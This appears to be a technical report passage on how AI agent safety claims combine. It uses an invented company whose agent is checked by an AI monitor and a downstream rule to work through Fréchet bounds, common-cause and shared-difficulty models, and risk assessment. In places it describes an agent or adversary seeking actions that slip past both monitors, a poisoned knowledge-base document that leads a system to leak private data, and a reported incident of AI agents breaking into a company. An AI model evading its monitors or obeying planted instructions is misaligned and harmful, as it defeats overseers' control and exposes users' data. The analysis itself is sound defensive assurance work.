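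Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards is not safe in the same way, because it requires the safeguards to fail independently. In RobotCorp's case, the claim about code review requires that its main parts share no failure mode, and the team recorded an open doubt of high severity about whether this holds. They also called for measuring whether the automated checking tools miss the same faults. If the tools do, several may catch no more than one would. A tool that the agent helped to write wouldn't count towards the required diversity.

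The team had no evidence yet for the new controls and still had questions about slow responses, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. A short role-play in an invented company can't show how often such attempts would fail. Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the earlier review, so the trial isn't an independent check of its findings. But the main obstacle comes from the wording of DeepMind's claim, and any outside customer would face it.

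Barrett and colleagues ask AI developers to supply customers with:

- the conditions under which a component's claim holds, and the integrator's obligations
- an analysis of how the model can fail, including how reliable it is
- test results that customers can use to judge how capable an adversary their own controls must withstand, tied to an identified configuration

The external review adds that developers should state how long a case is valid and which changes would invalidate it. If a case depends on oversight, they should also give evidence that the oversight is in place.

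An inability case that assumed no oversight would be the easiest to reuse. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable systems, and cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They know of no case that shows a model is safe in every setting because its goals are aligned with people's. For now, customers have to build their own control cases.

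### Claims that software can combine

A company that updates its components every week would struggle to recheck all these conditions by hand. In the Composable Assurance Framework, Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes writing claims in a form that software can read and combine. Each claim, called a formal safety assertion, has six parts:

| Part | Zhao's example for an image classifier |
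|---|---|
| Property | Robustness to a certain kind of attack |
| Description | The same property in words |
| Metric | Accuracy on images altered by a named attack of a stated strength |
| Value | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A digital fingerprint of the model and a link to the test log |
| Context | Model design, dataset and software version |

The property, metric and value form a guarantee, and the context can hold conditions of use. The fingerprint shows whether the company is running the model the supplier tested. But the format has no separate place for known failure modes or the integrator's duties.

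Three kinds of rule then combine the assertions. A propagation rule applies when one thing turns into another, as when a developer trains a model on a dataset. In Zhao's example, the dataset starts with a yes-or-no assertion that it contains no personal information. After training, the rule replaces this assertion with a score for how well the model resists revealing what it has memorised. The developer has to measure that score by attacking the model, because the rule can't calculate it from the earlier assertion.

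An aggregation rule combines assertions about components that work side by side.

A dependency rule is a logical link between a broad claim and the narrower ones beneath it. It doesn't describe whether components fail together. In the example, the claim that a question-answering system is truthful depends on the accuracy of its data and its retrieval of relevant documents. Zhao writes this as a one-way implication: if the system is truthful, both narrower claims have been verified. A failure to verify either one would therefore disprove truthfulness, but verifying both wouldn't prove it, since a model can misreport an accurate document. Zhao's sample deployment check nevertheless treats evidence for the narrower claims as enough.

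### When taking the lower score is conservative

Zhao illustrates aggregation with two models that vote on an answer. One has a robustness score of 0.8 and the other 0.6, and Zhao suggests that a conservative rule would give the pair the lower score.

Whether this is conservative depends on how the models are combined. Suppose the scores are the shares of 100 attacked images that each model classifies correctly, so one is right on 80 and the other on 60. Two voters have no majority when they disagree, so the result depends on what happens then:

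| The pair succeeds if | Fewest successes | Most successes |
|---|---|---|
| either model is right | 80 | 100 |
| both models are right | 40 | 60 |

Suppose one model is right on 80 of 100 images, another is right on 60, and the pair is given a score of 0.6. If only one model has to be right, the pair succeeds on at least 80 images, so 0.6 is very cautious. If both must be right, 0.6 is the best possible result. The pair could succeed on as few as 40 images, because the first model's 20 errors and the second's 40 might all fall on different images.

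Even a true majority vote can be less accurate than each of the models voting. Suppose three models each classify 60 of 100 images correctly. All three could be right on the same 40 images, while each is right on a different 20 of the remaining 60. The majority would then be right on only 40 images, an accuracy of 0.4, although each model's accuracy is 0.6.

In the invented company, either check can block an action, and each stops 90% of harmful actions. Together they must stop at least 90%, so using the lower score is conservative. It allows for up to 100 harms a year, compared with 10 if the company multiplied the miss rates.

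The same rule fails for harmless actions, which go ahead only if both checks pass them. Suppose each check wrongly blocks 10,000 harmless actions a year. Taking the worse of the two results gives 10,000 blocked actions, but the total could be 20,000 if the checks block no actions in common. Using the worse result can therefore be conservative for one property of a system and optimistic for another.

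Taking the lower score also assumes that combining the components doesn't change how either performs. If staff made the monitor less sensitive because they trusted the second check, the monitor's old score would no longer apply. The scores must also measure the same thing under the same conditions. Software could use the context field to compare the test conditions, but somebody still has to choose a rule that fits how the components are connected.

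### Two safe components that are unsafe together

Taking the lower score also can't reveal a danger that neither component poses alone. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it cannot reach a forbidden capability and 0 if it can. Two agents that each score 1 would receive a combined score of 1. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two such agents can reach a forbidden capability together, in which case the correct combined score is 0.

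In Spera's model, a capability is something a system can do, and rules specify which capabilities jointly produce others. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything obtained by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*, which is forbidden. In the invented company, *u*₁ could be deleting live databases, *u*₂ deleting their backups, and *f* destroying data permanently. One agent has *u*₁ and another has *u*₂.

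| Capabilities held | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete live databases | cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} | Yes, because the backups remain |
| Delete backups | cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂} | Yes, because the live databases remain |
| Both | cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*} | No |

A diagram with simple arrows from one capability to another can't show that *f* requires two conditions together. An arrow from *u*₁ to *f* would mean that the ability to delete live databases was enough by itself to reach *f*. If the diagram had only such arrows, one agent could already reach alone anything the two could reach together. The diagram has to join the two conditions with an explicit "and", as a fault tree does.

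The theorem shows that two components that are each safe alone are not necessarily safe together. It doesn't show that most combinations are unsafe, or that any particular combination is. Spera acknowledges that this effect was already known in logic and computer security, and presents the contribution as a precise version of it for AI agents.

Spera also concludes that checking components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee of system safety. This is right for unconditional claims, but a claim can include the conditions under which it holds. The first agent's safety case could claim that the agent cannot permanently destroy data provided that nothing else in the system can delete the backups. Connecting the second agent would break that condition, and the integrator would know that the claim no longer held. However, someone must have thought of the rule to write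 the condition.

If the rules are known, it is easy to check a particular combination by pooling the agents' capabilities and computing the closure. Spera also proposes listing the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one capability is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets. Spera claims that testing whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would mean that there is probably no fast general method. This appears to be a mistake, because the test only requires computing the closure of the whole set and then repeating the calculation with each capability removed in turn. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still be slow, since there may be an enormous number of them. The apparent mistake doesn't affect the counterexample, which can be checked by hand.

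Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks in which AI systems use several tools, to see how common "and" rules are. About 42.6% of the tasks contained a step that needed two or more earlier results together. An automated rule identified many of these steps, and Spera had not yet completed a planned check on two other datasets. The figure suggests that simple arrows would misrepresent many real systems. It doesn't estimate how often agents acquire dangerous capabilities together, because it also counts ordinary steps, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

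The model treats every capability as either present or absent and every rule as certain to work. It therefore cannot distinguish two agents that would destroy a database and its backup once in ten years from two that would do it every day. Spera leaves rules that work only some of the time as an open problem.

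## Calculating the worst case without assuming independence

A company that has measured each check separately, but doesn't know how their misses overlap, can calculate the highest possible joint miss rate. In the invented system, the worst case is 100 harms a year if the measured miss rates still hold, and 1,000 if they don't. A different calculation gives a lower figure only if one check is so simple that it may never fail.

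### The Fréchet bounds

Suppose the monitor misses a share *p* of harmful actions and the downstream check misses a share *q*. Any action that both miss is counted in both *p* and *q*, so the share that both miss can be at most the smaller of the two.

The lower limit comes from a lack of room. If *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, the two sets of misses can't fit side by side within the harmful actions, and they must overlap by at least *p* + *q* − 1. Otherwise they may not overlap at all. Together:

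max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet. They hold whatever makes the checks fail together. Without more information nobody can narrow them, because both extremes fit the company's test results:

| Of 1,000 harmful actions | No overlap | Independence | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks stop it | 800 | 810 | 900 |
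| Only the monitor misses it | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Only the downstream check misses it | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Both miss it | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The upper limit depends only on the better check. If the downstream check missed 5% of harmful actions, the upper limit would be 50 harms a year whether the monitor missed 10% or 90%. The lower limit is above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one check misses 70% of harmful actions and the other misses 60%, at least 30% must get past both.

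Breaking test results down by type of action can lower the worst case without assuming independence. Suppose 500 of the harmful actions are deletions and 500 are permission changes. The monitor misses 80 deletions and 20 permission changes, and the downstream check misses 20 deletions and 80 permission changes. Each misses 100 actions in total, so the totals alone allow as many as 100 harms. But the two can jointly miss at most 20 actions of each type, which lowers the worst case to 40 harms.

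### When the miss rates cannot be trusted

The ceiling of 100 relies on the better check's miss rate, which may not hold in use because an adversary could look for harmful actions that both checks pass and propose only those. The adversary could be an outsider who plants instructions in a document, or the agent itself if it is trying to evade its checks.

The mix of actions can also change unintentionally, for example when the company retrains the agent. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that AI systems often work in settings that engineers can't fully specify in advance, and that conditions can shift after the design is finished. It also says that neural networks are usually not robust on unseen inputs.

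If the company can't trust either rate, both could be as high as 1, and all 1,000 harmful actions could get through. The total could be even higher, because the 1,000 figure comes from records of what the agent has proposed so far, and an agent trying to cause harm could propose more.

Each figure therefore needs different evidence:

| Harms a year | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
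| 10 | Both miss rates hold, and the checks fail independently | Tests of both checks on the same actions, in which their misses overlap no more than chance would produce |
| Up to 100 | The better check's miss rate holds in use | Tests on the kinds of action this agent now proposes, with the checks connected as they are in operation |
| Up to 1,000 | The number of harmful proposals doesn't rise | Records of the agent's proposals, and a reason to expect no increase |

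The ceiling can also fall between 100 and 1,000. Suppose testers who try to get past the monitor succeed with 40% of harmful actions, and the company has good reason to think a real adversary would do no better. The ceiling is then 400, even if the downstream check catches nothing. Test results also have a margin of error. A check that misses 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen actions could have a true miss rate of nearly 12% (at 95% confidence), so a careful company would raise its ceiling from 100 to about 120.

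These figures leave out any hazard that is missing from the map. For example, the agent might attach customer records to support tickets that an outside contractor can read. If nobody at the company has thought of this as harmful, these actions aren't among the 1,000 and neither check looks for them.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace modern aircraft accidents to safety requirements that didn't deal with a hazard, rather than to software that broke its specification. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, in which the designers hadn't dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Nuclear engineers try to limit such gaps by defining "design basis events", the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing something similar for AI, but warn that it may be difficult to list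 enough events.

### Adding more checks

The gap between independence and the worst case grows with every layer. If each check misses 10% of harmful actions, the expected harms per year are:

| Number of checks | Independence | Fréchet ceiling | No credit for any check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |

The Fréchet ceiling falls only when the company adds a check that is better than its best existing one. A company judged on this figure alone would have no reason to add a third check of the same quality, even though that check might stop most of the remaining harm. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a second component developed by a different team probably makes a system much safer but increases confidence in it less, because nobody can say how much the component helps in a particular case.

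Whether the ceiling helps with a decision depends on how much harm the company will accept. If the limit is 150 harms a year, a ceiling of 100 shows that the system meets it. If the limit is 50, the company can't tell from the ceiling whether the system meets it, because the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. A ceiling above the limit therefore isn't evidence that the system is unsafe.

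Measuring some of the overlap can make the ceiling useful again. If tests show that two of the checks both miss the same 30 of the 1,000 actions, then at most 30 can get past every check in any larger set that includes those two.

### Putting a number on the doubt about independence

Some engineers look for a figure between the extremes by multiplying failure rates that they believe are pessimistic. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a case from the licensing of a protection system with two channels, either of which could make the system safe. The system had to fail on no more than one in a million demands (occasions when it has to act). The engineers claimed failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for the channels. They believed these claims were conservative enough that the product, 10⁻⁶, would be a safe figure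 even if the failures were somewhat dependent.

Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the engineers were trading pessimism about each channel against optimism about their joint behaviour, without showing that the pessimism was large enough. They propose stating the doubt directly. Let *d* be the assessor's probability that the channels fail together more often than independent channels would. If they do, the joint failure rate could be as high as that of the better channel. The expected joint failure rate is then at most:

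(1 − *d*) × *pq* + *d* × min(*p*, *q*)

If the invented company has 10% doubt, its ceiling is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 harms a year, and 10 of those harms come from the doubt. If it has 50% doubt, the ceiling is 55.

The ceiling can fall as the system runs without failing. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, each channel fails on one demand in a thousand and the assessor's doubt is 10%. The ceiling starts at about 10⁻⁴ and falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ after 2,000 demands without a system failure. The company would still have to justify its starting value of *d*.

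### A check that may never fail

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the question of overlap for one kind of system. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

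They call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it is used. Since nobody can be certain of this, the assessor gives a probability that the channel is imperfect.

The invented company can't use this result with its present checks, because each has missed 100 harmful actions and so is certainly imperfect. Suppose it replaces the downstream check with a simple rule that the execution software refuses to delete anything unless a complete copy exists in a store the agent can't alter. Suppose also that all 1,000 harmful actions are deletions of data the company still needs, so a perfect rule would prevent all the harm. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that the rule has a flaw, such as treating a half-finished copy as complete.

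The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Harm occurs only if the monitor and the rule both miss the same action.
2. A perfect rule never misses, so harm requires the monitor to miss the action and the rule to be imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect rule would fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the monitor does.
4. The probability that a harmful action gets through is therefore at most the probability that the monitor misses it and the rule is imperfect.
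5. Whether the rule is imperfect is a fixed fact about the rule, and it is the same for every action. Learning that fact would tell the company nothing about whether the monitor will miss this particular action, so it is valid to multiply the two probabilities.

The result is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 20 harms a year.

The fifth step doesn't work for two ordinary checks because they tend to find the same actions difficult, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely. The rule's imperfection, by contrast, isn't tied to any particular action.

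The figure of 20 is an average over the company's uncertainty about the rule, and there may never be a year with about 20 harms. The company is 80% confident that the rule is perfect, in which case there will be no harms. There could be up to 100 every year if the rule is imperfect, which the company thinks is 20% likely. A company that couldn't survive a year with 100 harms should pay more attention to that 20% chance than to the average.

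Both checks could also fail for a reason that lies above them, such as a misunderstanding about which data the company needs to keep. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability *C*, and assume that if there is such a fault, the system always fails. With *p*A for the failure probability of the ordinary channel and *p*B for the probability that the simple one is imperfect, the ceiling becomes:

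*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

If the company sets *C* at 1%, its ceiling rises from 20 harms to about 30. In Littlewood and Rushby's illustration, *C* is 10⁻⁵, *p*A is 10⁻³ and *p*B is 10⁻². The ceiling is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from *C*. They chose a cautious value for *p*B because, they acknowledged, nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection.

### Continuous operation and false alarms

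The Sizewell systems wait for a demand, but many systems act all the time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the result to what they call monitored architectures, in which an operational channel does the work and a simple monitor can raise an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is at most:

*M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁

Here *F* is the rate at which the operational channel violates a safety requirement, and *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting these violations. *M*₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the channel and monitor share, such as a sensor. In the invented company, the operational channel can be the agent and its AI monitor together, which let through 100 harmful deletions a year. The copy rule serves as the simple monitor. The ceiling is again 100 × 0.2 = 20 harms a year, plus *M*₁.

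The formula for false alarms is similar, *M*₂ + *R* × *P*₂. *P*₂ is the probability that the simple monitor is imperfect in a way that causes false alarms, *R* is how often it would then raise them, and *M*₂ again covers shared mechanisms. If there is a 10% chance that a bug makes the rule refuse deletions of data that does have a copy, and it would then refuse 5,000 such deletions a year, the company should expect up to 500 wrongful refusals a year, plus *M*₂.

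Multiplying the rates of harm and wrongful refusal by their respective costs makes them comparable. If a harm costs $10,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $50, then without the shared terms the expected cost is at most $200,000 for harms and $25,000 for refusals. Littlewood and Rushby warn that false alarms can have the larger expected cost when they are dangerous.

They give an example in which the monitor had no fault. In 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate that high as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while. The monitor met its specification, but a high roll rate was not a reliable sign of faulty data.

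How well a specification matches the real danger varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby argue that engineers must measure the match as a reliability and can't claim it is perfect. The company's copy rule has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It blocks the deletion of a worthless file that has no copy, but this doesn't count as an imperfection because the rule is working as specified.

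Suppressing false alarms can also make a monitor depend on the system it is watching. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still giving correct commands, but a fault prevented those commands from reaching the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably required both computers to fail in order to avoid false alarms.

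### Uncertain probabilities and "quasi-perfect" channels

Multiplying 10% by 20% treats both numbers as known. In practice the company would be unsure of each, and its doubts might be linked. For example, if the monitor failed more often than expected, the company might suspect that its developers had misunderstood the task, and so also trust the rule less.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives limits that hold however the doubts are linked. By one result, an assessor can multiply the claims and add the doubts. Suppose the company is 95% sure that the monitor misses at most 10% of harmful actions, and 90% sure that the rule's probability of imperfection is at most 20%. It can then be at least 85% sure that the ceiling of 20 harms a year is right.

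The other 15% matters a great deal if the company wants an average. In the worst case, the doubts overlap as much as possible:

| Probability | What is wrong | Harms a year | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Both claims | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5% | Only the claim about the rule | 100 | 5 |
| 90% | Neither claim | 20 | 18 |

The average is then 73 harms a year. The effect is more extreme when the claims are stronger. In Littlewood and Povyakalo's example, the assessor is 95% confident in each of two claims, 10⁻⁵ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other. The product of the claims is 10⁻⁷, but the ceiling on the average is about 0.05, because there is a 5% chance that both claims are completely wrong. If the assessor can rule out values worse than 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, the ceiling falls to 10⁻⁵. The calculation is therefore of little use unless the assessor has good reason to rule out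 extreme values.

It is also hard to gather evidence that a channel is perfect, because a long run without failures could mean only that it fails extremely rarely. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) reports that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests would not increase confidence in perfection.

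They therefore work with a weaker property. A channel is "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure on demand is no more than some very small number ε. For a reactor protection system that faces about 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of about 10⁻⁴ would give a 99% chance of no failures. If *p*B is now the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect, the ceiling is:

ε × (1 − *p*B) + *p*A × *p*B

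In the invented company, an ε of 0.001 would raise the ceiling from 20 harms a year to 20.8, but the company could learn more from its tests. With one set of illustrative beliefs, Zhao and colleagues find that ten million tests without a failure lower the ceiling to about 10⁻⁶ using quasi-perfection, but only to 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ using perfection. After 100,000 tests, the two ceilings are almost the same. They accept that their results may sometimes be too conservative to be useful, and suggest that anyone who thinks so should offer another way to support the claim.

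### Which AI monitors could be perfect

A language model that reads each action and judges whether it is harmful is a poor candidate. If the model has ever missed a harmful action, its probability of imperfection is 1, and only the other check reduces the calculated probability of failure. If it hasn't missed one yet, the company still has little basis for claiming that the model never will. Littlewood and Rushby would look for a formal specification of what the channel must do, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. Nobody has a formal specification of "harmful" that covers everything an agent might do. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers can currently test learned components only from the outside, and that such tests provide very low confidence.

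Simple programs around the model are better candidates. Examples include the copy rule, a limit on deletions per hour, and a block on outside network connections. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard of this kind when it is hard to produce a good result but easy to check one. They point out that a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, are enough to monitor the state of a reactor core. Software can generate some monitors from a formal requirement, along with a proof that they are correct. But the claim for such a monitor is narrow. A limit on deletions could work perfectly and still allow a single deletion that ruins the company. For harms such as misleading advice, it is hard to see what simple quantity a guard could check.

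A perfect rule would stop every harmful deletion, including any chosen by an adversary. But a hostile agent that discovered a flaw in the rule might try harder to get past the monitor. The monitor's misses would then be related to the rule's imperfection, and the fifth step of the argument would fail. The company should therefore give the monitor no credit in this case, which leaves a ceiling of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 harms a year.

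Even the 20% may be too low when the agent is hostile. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. A rule that would never fail with a cooperative agent may have a flaw that only a hostile agent would look for, so the company would need evidence from people who had tried to break the rule.

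## Estimating joint failure with a model of the dependence

The invented company should expect 10 harms a year if its two checks fail independently, and at most 100 (the Fréchet ceiling) if their misses overlap completely. To get a figure in between, it needs a model of why the checks fail together. Probabilistic propagation means calculating system failure from an explicit, estimated model of this kind. Two well-known models can give 18.1 and 32.5 harms a year for checks with the same miss rates.

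### A shared cause: the beta-factor model

The beta-factor model deals with common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each check's failures comes from one cause that always defeats both checks, and that the checks otherwise fail independently. If both checks have the miss rate *Q*:

joint miss rate ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

With *Q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, or 18.1 harms a year. The shared cause lets 10 harmful actions past both checks. Each check also misses 90 actions from independent causes, and by chance both miss about 8.1 of the same actions this way.

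The out-of-date inventory fits this model well. In the fault-tree example, 20 of each check's 100 misses involved databases missing from the inventory, so β was 0.2. The formula then gives 26.4 harms a year, close to the fault tree's 26.5.

The shared cause matters even more when components are reliable. Suppose two hardware channels each fail once in 10,000 demands and β is 0.1. The shared cause makes both fail about once in 100,000 demands, while unrelated failures coincide less than once in 100 million demands.

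The model comes from the nuclear industry, where Fleming described it in a report for the reactor company General Atomic. Engineers still draw on that report, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on systems whose parts can fail simultaneously, cites it alongside US guidelines on common-cause failures. For hardware, engineers estimate β from records of past failures in similar equipment or from a checklist. The checklist in the industrial standard IEC 61508 scores a system on factors such as how well its channels are separated and how much their designs differ, and a better score gives a lower β.

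There appears to be no established β for AI monitors. Many plants use similar valves and sensors for years, so engineers have failure records to learn from. AI monitors change often, and a β measured for one pair might not apply to another pair, or to the same pair after retraining. The value of 0.1 used here is only an illustration.

### Shared difficulty: the Eckhardt–Lee model

Shared difficulty needs a different model. The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies programs that separate teams write for the same task. It shows that if some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence would predict.

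For each case *x*, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a check misses it. The model assumes that the checks fail independently on any given case, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². The average over all cases is:

joint miss rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It can't be negative, so this model never gives a lower probability of joint failure than assuming independence does. The two probabilities are equal only if every case is equally hard.

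Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 harmful actions are hard to recognise, like the deletion of the folder called "temp_old":

| | Easy actions | Hard actions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that each check misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Share that both miss | 0.25% | 30.25% | 3.25% |
| Harms a year | 2.25 | 30.25 | 32.5 |

Each check still misses 10% overall, but the company should now expect 32.5 harms a year. The hard actions make up a tenth of the total and cause 93% of the harm.

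This is an average over the pairs of checks that separate teams might have built. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that this average doesn't predict the reliability of the specific pair the company has. The general effect occurs in practice. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures where independence predicted about 115.

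The beta-factor and Eckhardt–Lee models also disagree about the value of adding more checks. If each extra check has the same miss rate, the expected harms per year are:

| Number of checks | Independence | Beta-factor (β = 0.1) | Eckhardt–Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 18.1 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.2 |

In the beta-factor model, the shared cause defeats every check, so adding checks never reduces the number of harms below 10. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, each new check has another chance to catch a hard action.

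The two models would still disagree about a third check even if both fit the existing pair perfectly. A β of about 0.27 would also give 32.5 harms with two checks, but 27.6 with three, compared with 16.8 under Eckhardt–Lee. Knowing how often two checks fail together is therefore not enough to work out how much a third would help.

### Checks that find different cases hard

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to checks built by different methods, which may find different cases hard. Each check now has its own difficulty function, θA or θB:

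joint miss rate = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two checks fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the monitor reads the text of a command, while the downstream check counts live connections to the database. Each finds 100 actions hard and misses 55% of them, along with 5% of the rest. The result depends on how many actions are hard for both:

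| Actions hard for both checks | Covariance | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0025 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.0225 | 32.5 |

The company should therefore look for a second check that tends to fail on different actions from the first. Hiring a different team may not achieve this if both teams use the same method.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* suggests that the covariance probably won't be negative in practice, and notes that the Eckhardt–Lee result is then the worst case. This holds only within the model, which still assumes that the checks fail independently on each action. However, Zavala and Huhns (2008) cite experiments that found negative dependence, in which combinations of different procedures for finding software faults did better than they would have if the procedures had failed independently.

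### The example as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, with arrows that show which facts affect the probabilities of others. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of the nodes that point to it. The Eckhardt–Lee example needs only two nodes, with an arrow from the monitor's result to the downstream check's result:

| Monitor's result | Probability | Downstream check then misses | Probability of both |
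|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the harmful action | 10% | 32.5% | 3.25% |
| Stops it | 90% | 7.5% | 6.75% |

Only the first row leads to harm, at 32.5 harms a year, because the monitor has already stopped the actions in the second row. The downstream check's 32.5% miss rate in the first row depends on the mix of actions the monitor misses. Of those 100 actions, 55 are hard and 45 are easy, and the downstream check misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones.

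Adding a third node for difficulty, with arrows to both checks, lets the company calculate what would happen if the mix of easy and hard actions changed. If the number of hard actions doubled to 200 out of 1,000, each check's miss rate would rise from 10% to 15%, and the number of harms would nearly double, from 32.5 to 62.5. Without this node, the company would have to measure the probabilities again.

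A network can also include a cascade. He and Yu split the covariance between two reviewers' failures into a part that comes from a shared cause and a part that remains once the state of that cause is known. The beta-factor, Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models all assume the remaining part is zero. That assumption is wrong for the invented company's "cleared" stamp, which weakens the downstream check on the very actions the monitor has missed.

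To include the stamp, the company would add an arrow from the monitor to the downstream check and keep the difficulty node and its arrows. Suppose the stamp raises the downstream check's miss rate to 10% on easy actions and 70% on hard ones. The joint miss rate is then 0.9 × 5% × 10% + 0.1 × 55% × 70% = 4.3%, or 43 harms a year.

### Larger networks, Markov models and simulation

The company would need a larger network if several shared causes acted at once, such as an out-of-date inventory, a common base model and a class of hard actions. The tables soon become difficult to fill in, because a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers the usual approach manageable for small networks but not for very complex ones. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers specify the overall probability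 of each option and describe the dependencies with formulas, so that software can calculate the full tables.

A Markov model is useful when failures last for some time and then end. The engineer lists the states the system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them, assuming that the next move depends only on the present state. For example, if the inventory stays accurate for 90 days on average and then takes 10 days to correct, it is out of date 10% of the time. The harms this causes will cluster in the periods when it is out of date, which could matter if the company can recover only a few databases at once.

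Simulation is needed when the system's behaviour is too complicated to describe with a manageable list of states. For example, alerts might pile up in a queue, the engineer might read them less carefully as the queue grows, and the agent might try a different command each time a check blocks one. A program can simulate thousands of years of operation and count the harms, but the result still depends on the rules chosen for the agent, the checks and the engineer.

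### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines many such calculations to estimate how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of sequences of events that would damage a reactor core. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers and researchers have made only limited use of established risk-analysis methods for the most advanced AI.

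*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers can't calculate an AI model's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, as they would for a power grid, because neural networks don't divide neatly into such parts. An AI system may also fail in new ways.

Their assessors instead trace pathways from a feature of the AI system to a harm in the world. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the system's knowledge base. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine query, follows the instructions hidden in it and sends private data to an outsider. The assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of such scenarios in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for instance, that would be partial evidence for one step of a pathway.

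The framework also has 26 "propagation operators" in seven categories, which describe how risks spread, change or grow between steps. Four of them apply readily to the invented company:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Small harms add up to a large one | The agent deletes a few useful files every day |
| Correlation | Many copies or users make related decisions | Fifty companies run the same agent, and it deletes the same kind of backup at each |
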